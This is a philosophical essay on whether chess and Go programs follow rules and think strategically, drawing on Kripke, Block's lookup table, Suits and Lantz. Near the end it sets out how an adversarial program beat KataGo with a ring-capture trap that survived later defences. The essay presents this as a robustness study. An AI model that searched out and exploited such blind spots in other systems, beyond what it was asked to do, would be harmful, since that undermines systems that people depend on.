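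The natural answer, that the machine would give the product if it never broke down, depends on what counts as breaking down. Kripke's main point, on Burgess's account, is that this is not a purely physical matter. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics contains nothing about what objects are supposed to do. An object can malfunction only when someone regards it as carrying out a particular program, and the same event might be a fault under one program and correct under another. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes the resulting circle, in which we have to idealise the machine's behaviour to find out which function it computes, but can idealise it only if we already know the function.

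People rarely notice this circularity because they know who built their machines and for what purpose. Kripke asks about an object that fell from the sky.

Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, presents the problem as one about functions with an infinite domain. Chess, however, has only finitely many positions, so one could in principle test a chess program on all of them. For noughts and crosses, a computer could do this in moments. The tester would then know everything the program does, but would still need to know what it is supposed to do before calling any move a mistake.

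### A faulty castling move

Suppose a search program has played thousands of games of chess without an illegal move. When a player castles, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook jumps to the king's other side. The rules forbid this if an enemy piece attacks the square that the king crosses. Because of a coding error, the program fails to apply this restriction in exactly one position, where White's king would go from e1 to g1 although a black knight on g3 attacks f1. The position has never arisen in any game. One could describe another game, near-chess, that has all the rules of chess and an exception that permits castling in this position. Is the program following the rules of chess badly, or the rules of near-chess correctly?

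Suppose near-chess differs from chess only in allowing castling in one position where chess forbids it, and a program has never reached that position. The program's past games fit the rules of both. An engineer who studied the code could find out that the program would castle there, but not whether castling would be a mistake. If a program's rules are simply whatever it is disposed to do, then this program plays near-chess perfectly, and no program could ever break its own rules.

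The slip is part of the program and stays there until somebody repairs it. This counts against the reply that the program is really disposed to play chess and that the slip masks this disposition, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this kind of reply for human rule-followers, because some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and belong to the person.

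The machine in the castling case has not broken down either, since every circuit works and it carries out its program's instructions exactly. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, complains that philosophers have confused miscomputation (computing incorrectly) with the malfunction of a mechanism. If there is an error in the castling case, it is against the rules of the game, and something has to make those the right rules for judging the program.

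One possible standard is what the designers intended. They set out to write a chess program, so the castling move is a mistake. They need not have thought about this position, as long as they would have said, if asked, that the king may not cross f1. But if a prankster had written identical code and included the exception on purpose, the same move would be correct. This standard therefore depends on facts outside the machine. It also raises the same problem about the designers, since we can ask what makes it true that they had chess in mind and not near-chess.

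The practice of chess players is a firmer basis for an answer. In a tournament, the arbiter would disallow the move whatever the programmer intended, so even the prankster's program would be playing chess illegally. Yet if chess players everywhere adopted the exception, the move would become legal without any change in the machine. If somebody wrote a program for private amusement and never let anyone play against it, its connection to the practice would be weaker.

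A training objective, the measure of success by which a network learns, gives a less definite answer. Suppose nobody wrote a castling rule for the player, and a network instead learned by trial and error, with a referee program penalising each illegal move. Suppose also that the position never came up, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged castling in it. The behaviour that training selected fits chess and near-chess equally well, so calling it pattern-governed, in Sellars's sense, doesn't settle which pattern governs it. One could appeal to what the referee program would have done. If it contains the correct castling rule, it would have penalised the move, which makes the move a mistake. If it contains the slip, the network has learned what its objective rewards, and the move is correct by that objective but a mistake by the designers' intentions.

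Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, generalise from cases where designers get something other than what they wanted. They argue that any rule or goal given to a machine has valid interpretations that its makers would disapprove of. Their example is the flying wedge in American football, in which a whole team linked arms in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. This was legal until the sport banned it, partly because it was dangerous and boring to watch. Wittgenstein's problem is different, because the pupil who writes 1004 disagrees about what the rule is, while the footballers could agree with everyone else about what the rules allowed and still find a strategy that nobody had expected. Similarly, a machine that wins by a legal trick its designers never imagined has not misread the rules.

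### Are people any better off?

Brains are also finite, make mistakes and eventually stop working, so Kripke's argument seems to apply to people as much as to machines. He raised the problem about people first, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives his example. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean "quaddition", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's earlier sums fit the suggestion. Similarly, if a human player has never met the position with the knight on g3, their past games are consistent with near-chess.

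A human chess player can tell us that castling is illegal in a given position. Burgess remarks that we can ask a person whether he is multiplying but can't ask a machine. We can now ask a language model about castling, however, and it may well give the same answer as the player. Either answer consists of more words, and a sceptic can ask what those words mean.

The only contrast Kripke draws between machines and brains is that a machine usually has designers, whose intentions can serve as a standard, while a brain has no such standard unless a god designed it and has told us the plan. This contrast doesn't favour brains. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that no physical thing can objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone. If that is true, people can objectively follow such rules only if they have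 something besides their physical properties.

Searle would answer that a rule's content is intrinsic to a conscious mind. He thinks there is a fact about which of two rules a driver follows, even when both rules predict the same driving. Kripke's sceptic asks for this kind of fact, and Searle assumes there is one without explaining what it consists in.

Followers of the philosopher David Lewis offer an explanation that doesn't depend on consciousness. They hold that the world contains natural distinctions, which Burgess compares to the planes along which a crystal splits. A diamond cutter doesn't have to trace the whole plane, because a tap is enough to split the crystal along it. Similarly, a limited number of calculations might be enough to pick out multiplication rather than nultiplication, because multiplication is the more natural function. Burgess finds this hard to believe but has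 no argument against it. If the explanation works, it should work for a calculator as well as for a person.

Stabler defends machines more directly, arguing that Kripke's criticisms do not defeat the usual definition of physical computation and that the definition need not be circular. If shared practice supplies the standard, as Wittgenstein suggests, anyone who wants to exclude machines needs a separate reason. Kripke's argument is therefore poor support for the view that people follow rules while machines merely conform to them.

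### "It only follows rules"

If following a rule only means behaving as it prescribes, then chess programs follow rules, but so do planets, falling stones and human players such as Garry Kasparov. In that sense machines do follow rules, but this doesn't show whether they think, because a thing can conform to a rule with or without thinking.

Searle holds that to follow a rule, one must be able to become aware of it, treat it as a standard and act on it voluntarily. If a chess program follows rules in this sense, it already has much of the intention and awareness that people deny it when they argue that machines only follow rules. Anyone who agrees with Searle that the program doesn't follow rules in this sense can't use "machines only follow rules" as a premise.

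We can use Sellars to restate the premise so that it is neither empty nor self-defeating. On this version, a machine's moves fit the rules because programmers or training put the pattern there, not because the machine recognises a rule. But people also acquire patterns through training. A driver who has lived in England for years keeps left without thinking about it, and we don't conclude that she can't plan a route. We can't tell from the origin of a player's habits whether it also aims to win, knows what the pieces are or compares its options.

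## Is playing well enough, or does it matter how the moves are produced?

One view is that strategic thought is just the ability to find good moves whatever an opponent does. If so, a machine with that ability thinks strategically, no matter how it finds the moves. This view is a form of behaviourism, which treats having a mind as a matter of what a creature does and would do in other circumstances.

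### Turing's test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made the best-known proposal of this sort. He thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by polling people on how they use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. The person's role is to help the interrogator, and the machine's is to mislead. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

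One of his sample questions is a chess problem. The interrogator has only a king, while the respondent has a king and a rook and is to move. After fifteen seconds, the respondent answers that the rook gives mate. The pause matters as well as the move, because the interrogator would recognize a machine that always answered instantly.

Turing claimed that passing his test would give us good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence like ours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains. He did not say that only a machine that passes can think. In a 1952 BBC broadcast that Shieber quotes, he added that a jury would have to judge quite a number of times. *Turing's Brainchild* compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement into a result nobody can dispute, and checkmate does the same in chess.

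Turing also thought it unfair to ask more of machines than we ask of each other. We can't observe other people's thoughts, and he remarked that we usually rely on the polite convention that everyone thinks. Chess players seem to do the same. Their ratings depend only on results, and a spectator who admires a grandmaster's deep plan has seen only the moves.

*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects that we don't start from performance, because we credit anyone who looks human with thought before we consider whether their replies make sense. Chess tournaments provide another objection, since organisers will disqualify a player who takes her moves from a phone hidden in the toilets, however good the moves are. People care how a player finds moves, but they rarely need to ask, because hardly any human could play well for hours without thinking about the game. We can't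 assume the same of a machine that plays well.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that performance alone is never enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent also depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent.

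Block attacks a version of behaviourism that is hard to refute, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Someone who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, still has this capacity, so neither is a counterexample. It is also hard to see how an unintelligent thing could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Likewise, a chess hustler can fake weakness by losing on purpose but would have to find strong moves to fake strength.

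Block's counterexample is a machine that takes its replies from a very long list of conversations. Before the test, programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might write that party's remarks as Block's Aunt Bertha would have said them. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. The machine's replies make sense whatever the interrogator types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

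In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that a lookup table with one fixed reply for each situation is essentially what game theorists call a pure strategy. If thinking strategically were the same as having a good strategy, a table listing a good move for every chess position would be a strategic thinker. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain what else strategic thinking involves.

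Block uses a chess example to answer behaviourists who might object that he is inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and keeps copying moves between the games. Both games are of grandmaster quality, and Jones is certain to score one point out of two. Anyone who learns of the trick stops thinking he is a genius, without changing what they mean by "genius".

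Jones would not know what to play if one of his opponents left, but the table doesn't depend on anyone else during the conversation. Block contrasts it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the table receive no signal from the interrogator, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine, but Block still finds no intelligence in it.

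Psychologism allows for thinkers that don't work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but have quite different psychological mechanisms from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that the table lacks, so his argument doesn't settle whether search programs and neural networks are intelligent.

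### How large is the table?

The table for noughts and crosses is small. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold one of two marks, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the grid, and only 5,478 of these can arise in play. A player who always goes first needs even fewer entries, because its own moves rule out most positions. Its table needs one opening move, a response to each of the opponent's 8 possible first moves, a response to each of the 8 × 6 possible sequences of the opponent's first two moves, and so on. That makes at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 entries.

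The American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions. The computer scientist John Tromp later estimated the number at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ by checking how many positions in a random sample were legal. A computer that filled in a table of these positions at a billion billion entries per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish.

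Conversation is far worse. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes quite arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred to the hour. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott restricts the interrogator to short messages made up mostly of common words, and still finds about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. Fifty turns would multiply this to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott himself gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but neither table would fit in the universe.)

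In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that machines can't reason. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each particular action, and that no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for all the contingencies of life. This is a good objection to lookup tables, but it doesn't apply to a machine that can use the same few instructions in countless situations.

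### Do impossible machines matter?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses the size of the table to defend Turing. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports his calculation, based on how much information space and time can hold and carry, that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test lasting at most a few seconds. Any machine that lasted longer would have to do something besides retrieve stored answers. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, add that Turing never defined thinking. He needed to claim only that machines that pass the test in the actual world think, and a machine that can't exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

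Block replies that his argument needs only a conceivable machine. The view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for sensible replies is a claim about a concept, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, whether or not anybody could build the machine. McDermott says he doesn't see what difference it makes which possible worlds we consider. It seems to matter, because Block and Turing's defenders are discussing separate claims. The table is a good objection to defining strategic thought as good play, but a poor reason to ignore good play as evidence, since a machine that plays well from unfamiliar positions over many whole games of chess can't be relying on a complete table.

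The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the size of Block's table when he responded to a draft of the paper in 1978. He proposed adding to the definition of intelligence a condition that the table fails badly. The capacity to respond sensibly would count as intelligence only if it avoided an exponential explosion, in which each further step of a task multiplies the work.

Block welcomed the proposal as conceding his point, because it judges a system partly by its inner processing. He also thought it faced a dilemma. If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a trimmed version of the table might qualify too. He also suggested that a computer could imitate a philosopher by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. The amount of computation need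 not grow explosively as the conversation goes on, but he doubted that the computer would be doing philosophy. Block admits that he only sketches this last argument. His first point is hard to dispute, though, and it means that he and Dennett agree that inner processing matters.

### Perfect play from a table

Chess has a real but much smaller counterpart to Block's machine. An endgame tablebase lists the result, with best play by both sides, of every position with only a few pieces left. Tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except those in which a player may still castle. The seven-piece tables alone cover about 4 × 10¹⁴ positions, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves. To play these endings perfectly, a program looks up the position after each legal move and chooses the move with the best entry.

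A program builds these tables backwards from checkmate. For king and queen against king, it goes through every arrangement of the three pieces and marks those where Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position from which White can reach one of these checkmates in a single move. For example, if White has a king on g6 and a queen on a7, and Black's king is on h8, White can checkmate by moving the queen to g7.

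The program next looks for positions where every Black move leads to one it has already marked as a win for White. If Black's king is on g8 instead and it is Black's turn, the king can go only to h8 or f8. The queen mates on g7 in one case and on f7 in the other, so this position is also a win for White. The program repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and all the remaining positions are draws. When a capture or promotion changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in the table for the new set.

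A program that plays from the finished table doesn't work out what Black might do next. The program that built the table had already checked every reply Black could make in every position, so the choosing was done before the game began. Similarly, when a grandmaster plays fifteen opening moves from memory, people still accept that the moves took thought, because the grandmaster worked them out at home, or an assistant did and deserves the credit.

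Block says that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to its programmers, because one of them must have thought of any clever pun it makes. It is less clear who deserves credit for a tablebase's moves, because no programmer thought of the moves in a 500-move win. Programmers wrote the procedure that found them. If anything weighed the options, it was the program that built the table. Whether such a program really weighs options is a question about search in general.

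Block would think this earlier work has no bearing on whether the machine is intelligent. He says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because the elementary processing it does when it replies disqualifies it.

McDermott, by contrast, thinks a table could inherit the intelligence of the program it came from. He supposes that a program could model Aunt Bertha well enough to have her beliefs and desires, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. Software engineers often speed up a program by doing part of its work in advance. One could do this for every message Aunt Bertha might receive in the first turn, then for every message in the second, and so on to the end of the hour. The replies stay the same at every step, and the program doesn't obviously stop being intelligent at any of them. The result is Block's table, so McDermott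 concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

We can try the same argument on an endgame. Suppose a program plays king and queen against king by searching, and an engineer stores its answers one position at a time. No single stored answer turns a program that searches into one that only looks up moves. But the gradual change still makes a real difference, because the program used to examine Black's replies during the game and no longer does once every answer is stored. McDermott shows that a table may be the product of an intelligent process, but not that such a process is still going on when the machine looks up a move.

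### Strategies without a strategist

Some strategies were never thought out by anyone, either before the contest or during it. The British biologist John Maynard Smith, working at first with George Price, brought game theory into the study of animal conflict in the 1970s. In his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, he used "strategy" in the game theorist's sense and applied it to creatures that may never work anything out.

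His best-known example has two strategies for animals of the same species that compete for something such as food. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threatening displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. Let *V* be the number of offspring an animal gains from the food, and *C* the number it loses from an injury. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets *V* and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get *V*/2 each on average, and two hawks get (*V* − *C*)/2, since each is equally likely to win or be injured.

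If *V* is 4 and *C* is 10, a lone hawk among doves gets 4 from each contest, while the doves get 2 from each other, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, each animal loses 3 per contest on average and a lone dove loses nothing, so doves spread. The mixture is stable when both strategies do equally well. If *p* is the proportion of hawks, that happens when *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*/2, which gives *p* = *V*/*C*, or 40 per cent. The population is also in balance if every animal fights like a hawk 40 per cent of the time.

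None of these animals has to know how harmful an injury would be or do the algebra. The whole explanation is that animals whose inherited behaviour suits the behaviour of the others leave more offspring. A strategy can even depend on circumstances. In the strategy Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", an animal fights like a hawk if it holds the territory and behaves like a dove if it is the intruder. An animal could follow that strategy by reacting to a familiar smell.

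In the hawk–dove game, a behaviour's effects, which depend on what others do, explain why it is common. An animal would be thinking strategically only if it chose the behaviour for those effects, and the explanation doesn't require any animal to do so. Behaviour can therefore be strategic even if no animal is thinking strategically.

Good play by a self-trained network doesn't by itself show that the network worked out its moves, because training, like natural selection, can reward a good move either way. But natural selection also produced human brains, which do make plans, so a network trained this way could still think ahead.

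### What good play is evidence of

In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2019) applies Block's objection to real machines. He thinks it applies directly to Deep Blue, which he describes as using a "look-up tree" and rules of thumb taken from human experts. That conclusion seems hasty, because Deep Blue had stored openings and endgame tables but calculated most of its other moves during the game. It generated and scored positions it had never stored, which Block's machine never does, whether or not this amounts to thought.

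Lyre finds the objection much less plausible against AlphaGo, a Go program. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo learned first from a database of millions of human moves and then from games against itself. Its 37th move in the second game went against long-standing Go wisdom and helped it win. Lyre holds that the more a system teaches itself, the less Block's objection applies to it.

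Because AlphaGo learned to play, the move can't simply repeat a programmer's idea. But for Block, what matters is how AlphaGo chose the move, and the fact that it learned doesn't explain that. The size of the game is a better reason to think it wasn't just retrieving a stored answer. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes about 10¹⁷² arrangements. No network could store an answer for each, so it must handle new positions using something they share with others. That could be a rough resemblance between patterns of stones, or something closer to a plan.

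Lyre concludes that performing as well as people is necessary but not sufficient for calling a system intelligent, and that someone must also examine, at least in part, how the system works inside. Strategic thought doesn't even require good play. A beginner who spends five minutes planning a trap and overlooks the obvious reply has thought strategically but played badly. Good play is better treated as evidence of strategic thought, and the strength of that evidence depends on how else the moves could have been produced. In noughts and crosses it is almost no evidence, because a program could play just as well by looking up its moves in 633 stored entries.

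Changing the rules can provide better evidence of how a machine produces its moves than watching it win more games. If the organisers limit queens to three squares per move, a lookup table for ordinary chess becomes unreliable, whereas a search program needs only a new rule for generating moves. Block could imagine a larger table that also covers the new game, but the original table is already too large to build, and each added variant makes it larger. Researchers can also examine a neural network in a way they could not have examined Kasparov, by reading its internal values while it plays and altering them to see whether its move changes.

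## Must a player know it is playing a game and accept the rules?

Some people agree that computers find excellent chess moves but deny that they are really playing chess. MIT Technology Review's *higher games* dismisses this as an excuse and asks what really playing chess would be. One serious answer is that a player has to know that chess is a game and accept its rules. If so, and if only a player can think strategically about a game, a machine could make perfect moves without thinking strategically.

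### Suits's definition of playing a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits developed the best-known definition of playing a game. In *What Is a Game?* (1967), he observed that anyone who only wanted a ball in a hole would put it there by hand, but a golfer hits it with a stick from several hundred yards away. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

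The full definition has four parts, three of which take their names from *ludus*, the Latin for game. The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that someone could bring about without playing. In chess, it is a position in which the opponent's king is under attack and cannot escape. The lusory means are the permitted ways of reaching this goal, which in chess are the legal moves. The constitutive rules forbid more efficient ways. A player could physically slide a knight along a diagonal to trap the king, but the rules allow a knight only an L-shaped jump. The lusory attitude is the player's knowing acceptance of these rules because they make the game possible.

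Suits needed the attitude to explain why sensible people accept less efficient means when better ones are available. Runners could cut across the infield, but they don't, because a race with short cuts would not be the race they came to run. A chess player doesn't move her knight diagonally for the same sort of reason. She may also want the prize money, but people can play chess without wanting that. A cheat can therefore reach the prelusory goal but can't win. For example, a boxer who shot his opponent would keep him down for a count of ten, but he would not have won the match.

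Chess fits the definition a little awkwardly. Suits said one can describe a prelusory goal independently of the game, yet he described the trapped king as immobilised "in terms of the rules of chess". *Illusory checkmates* argues that chess has no prelusory goal, because before anyone plays chess, nobody can know that a checkmate position is achievable. *On the Concept of a Game* rejects the whole definition, claiming its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Even if these critics are right, the lusory attitude could still matter, because people do keep to legal moves for the sake of the game.

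### A player with nothing to accept

A typical chess program lists the legal moves in a position and chooses from that list. Sliding a knight along a diagonal is never on the list, so the program doesn't decide against it. Suits's definition requires a player to accept the rules, but such a program seems to have no restriction to accept.

Suits describes two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and officials tell him that a rule forbids him to go through B, the quickest way. He obeys but would like the rule abolished. Jones is in a race to get from A to C without going through B, so he wants the rule to stay. We can add a third traveller, whose map doesn't show B. All three take the same route, but only Jones is playing a game. The chess program resembles the traveller with the incomplete map.

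People sometimes have no chance to break the rules either. Someone who plays on a website that blocks illegal moves can't move her knight diagonally, and if we also take away her phone and lock the door, she can't get help from a chess engine. She is surely still playing chess. Whether she is playing must therefore depend on how she regards the restriction, not on whether she can break it. Suits describes a person who wants to escape a labyrinth by finding the way through it and would turn down a lift in a friend's helicopter. That person has the lusory attitude even if no helicopter ever comes.

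An engineer could give a chess program something like the helicopter by adding diagonal slides to its list of moves. A search program such as Deep Blue would use them as soon as they led to higher scores, because it treats every move on the list as available. This is better evidence that it lacks the lusory attitude than its perfect record of legal moves is.

Genosko (2017) observes in a discussion of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Deep Blue doesn't cheat and has no moral responsibility for what it does. When Kasparov suspected cheating, he accused the programmers of hiding human experts behind the machine. This accusation made sense because only the people involved could have chosen to break the rules.

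A visitor to the website AskPhilosophers suggested that computer chess has no rules, only something like laws of nature, because some things happen in it and others don't. The philosopher Alexander George (2006) replied that human bodies and brains also act in accordance with laws of nature. He also asked whether human players are conscious of following rules or "just act". An experienced player probably doesn't think of sliding her knight along a diagonal any more than Deep Blue did, but she would object if her opponent tried it.

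### Insisting on the rules

The American philosopher John Haugeland made that kind of objection central to his account of rules. In the essay "Truth and Rule-Following", in his book *Having Thought* (1998), he distinguishes two sorts of skill, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains with chess examples. Mundane skills let a player recognise the pieces, move them and see that a king is in check. Constitutive skills let the player tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules.

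Suppose a player's only bishop started on a dark square, and she now finds it on a light one. Her mundane skills let her recognise the bishop and the colour of its square each time. The two observations conflict only because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of one colour. Her constitutive skill lets her recognise that something is wrong. She may have misread the board, or someone may have accidentally moved the piece.

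Haugeland also requires a commitment not to tolerate the discrepancy. The player must find out what went wrong and correct it or, if that fails, respond by "giving up the game". Someone who ignored the discrepancy and played on would be moving pieces without holding them to the rules of chess. Haugeland requires more than Suits does, because a player must care about everything that happens on the board, not just restrict her own moves.

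Chess programs already have part of this. Many reject an opponent's illegal move and wait for a legal one, so in some way they can tell legal moves from illegal ones. But a program that receives only the current position will calculate its next move as usual even if someone has shifted its bishop. Programmers could make it compare each position with the previous one and stop if legal play couldn't have led from one to the other. It would then behave much like a player who insists on the rules, but it could do this without being committed to them.

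Haugeland thought that computers could never supply the missing commitment. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, he says that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer can't refuse to carry out whichever program has the highest priority. He thinks taking responsibility for what one does is more than obeying another instruction, so he calls it "absurd, and even vile" to say that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule.

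His argument conflates a program's instructions with the rules of the game. A language model can carry out every step of its arithmetic correctly and still produce an illegal chess move. It could also, in principle, have an inner state that made it object to illegal moves while it carried out its instructions just as exactly. So the fact that a machine always executes its program doesn't show that it can't be committed to the rules of chess.

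Haugeland could reply that no such state would amount to responsibility. But he recognises both an ordinary kind of responsibility, which he calls "giving a damn", and a deeper kind that involves facing the possibility of giving up a whole way of understanding the world. Chess surely needs only the ordinary kind. A seven-year-old who protests when her brother moves his rook diagonally gives a damn about the rules, and she doesn't need to have faced that possibility to play.

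It may be impossible to test for commitment from the outside. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, draws on Haugeland to argue that rule-following requires resilience and a tendency to adjust one's behaviour to that of others in the community. He adds that an observer can't tell from a third-person point of view whether someone is following a rule or only showing a regularity, and must take the perspective of a member who shares the rules. If Huemer is right, an engineer could examine a chess program completely and still not know whether it was following the rules of chess. The answer would depend partly on whether we were prepared to treat the program as one of us, which makes it hard to use the commitment condition as evidence against the machine.

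### Hitting a ball against a wall

Phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience, provides a broader argument against machine players. People at a chessboard feel curiosity and doubt, watch each other's faces and share an understanding of what they are doing. On this view, the game exists through that shared understanding. Someone who hits a tennis ball against a wall is practising tennis but isn't playing it, since the wall has no aims and no interest in the result. Likewise, a person who plays chess against a computer is only practising, because they have no real opponent.

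The comparison fits the feelings involved, but it describes the moves poorly. A wall returns the ball according to the ball's speed and angle, wherever the player stands. A chess program chooses the reply that its own scoring rates worst for its opponent, so a person playing against it must anticipate replies aimed at her weaknesses and think much as she would against a human.

Phenomenologists could accept this and still say that the machine doesn't experience the game, and they may well be right. To conclude that it doesn't think strategically, they would also have to show that choosing a move for its effects requires experience. Describing what chess is like for people can't show this, because the experience might accompany the choice without being necessary for it.

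### A player or only a strategy?

In 2024 the game designer Frank Lantz argued, without appealing to feelings or to Searle, that no existing AI system could play a game. He starts with Bowser, the villain of the video game Super Mario Bros. Bowser looks like Mario's opponent but is part of the game, much as the net is part of tennis. Many video games let people play against an AI opponent chosen from a menu. Lantz asks us to imagine that this opponent and a villain in the game's story run on the same code. It would seem odd to say that one is playing and the other isn't.

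Lantz then turns to blackjack. A card with instructions for the best way to play is a strategy, and strategies don't play games, but a person who follows the card does. The dealer doesn't play, because she has to take cards by fixed rules and the players could demand a correction if she broke them. Lantz thinks the casino does play, because it decides to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices how it is doing and can change its approach or stop. He calls this seeing the game. He thinks AlphaGo and its successors can't do it and are very complex strategies, more like the card than the casino.

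A Go program, though, is a machine that works out what to do, not just a strategy. A strategy could also describe how a human player behaves. If we could list what Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would play in every position on a given afternoon, the list would be a strategy, but Carlsen would still be a player. Lantz therefore needs the further claim that programs don't notice, care or decide.

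His examples also separate playing from strategic thought. The person who follows the blackjack card is playing but may not be thinking about strategy. Lantz also counts a small child who barely understands the rules as a player, and even a dog that fetches a stick. If he is right about them, being a player requires very little strategic thought. A machine might also think strategically a great deal without being a player in his sense.

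Lantz admires Carlsen for finding classical chess stressful and boring, which shows that he isn't trapped inside the game. Suits would not have required players to have this distance from their game. He imagines George, a golfer who neglects his wife and six children for golf, and a racing driver who runs over a child because leaving the track would disqualify him. Suits insists that both are playing, however horrible their priorities. Brewin, in *On Being a Poor Sport*, disagrees about the driver, because he thinks that playing involves recognising that some things outside the game matter more. Suits seems right that George is playing golf, though, and George's obsession doesn't seem to stop him from planning his next shot. But George knows that golf is a game, and Lantz doubts that any Go program knows this about Go.

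### The trick that beat KataGo

Lantz bases this doubt mainly on the defeats of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes training another program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, but it did not play Go well in general.

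The attack exploits Go's capture rule, under which a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, then gradually surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help during the games.

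In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-built positions containing the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers defeated every defended program, mostly with other versions of the ring trick. Lantz had expected the KataGo team to patch the flaw, and the specific trick proved easier to patch than the underlying weakness.

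Lantz says that Go programs can't see that they are losing over and over again to a moron. This is true, but it may not be because they don't know what a game is. The KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked did not learn between games and kept no record of its earlier defeats. A human grandmaster with severe amnesia might also fall for the same trap repeatedly. Nobody would conclude that he didn't know what winning was, since he wouldn't remember the earlier defeats.

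The defeats within a single game are more revealing, because KataGo had the whole board available and still misjudged the ring. People make persistent mistakes too. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal after we measure them, but we can trust the measurement over our eyes. KataGo also has a second method, which is to search through possible continuations, but it uses the same network to choose which ones to examine. The search can therefore miss what the network has misjudged.

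A beginner who has just learned the rule of capture could trace the ring with a finger and count the empty points around it. KataGo's code also contains the rule and correctly removes captured groups of any shape. But the network that judges positions seems to have learned something that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings. This is a serious weakness in judging which stones are safe, and a stranger one than most human players have. It doesn't show that KataGo knew less about being in a game than it would have if it had won.

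Lantz's better point is that KataGo's developers noticed the losses, cared about them and decided to change the program, which he says is what playing a game looks like. The program did none of these things itself. He regards this as an engineering problem that people could solve, and says explicitly that, unlike Searle, he isn't claiming it's impossible.

### Games without instructions

KataGo never had to work out the rules of Go, because its programmers supplied them. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out rules for itself. It puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games on a grid without telling it what the actions do or what counts as success. The system has to experiment, form an idea of the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a system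 needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works will score badly.

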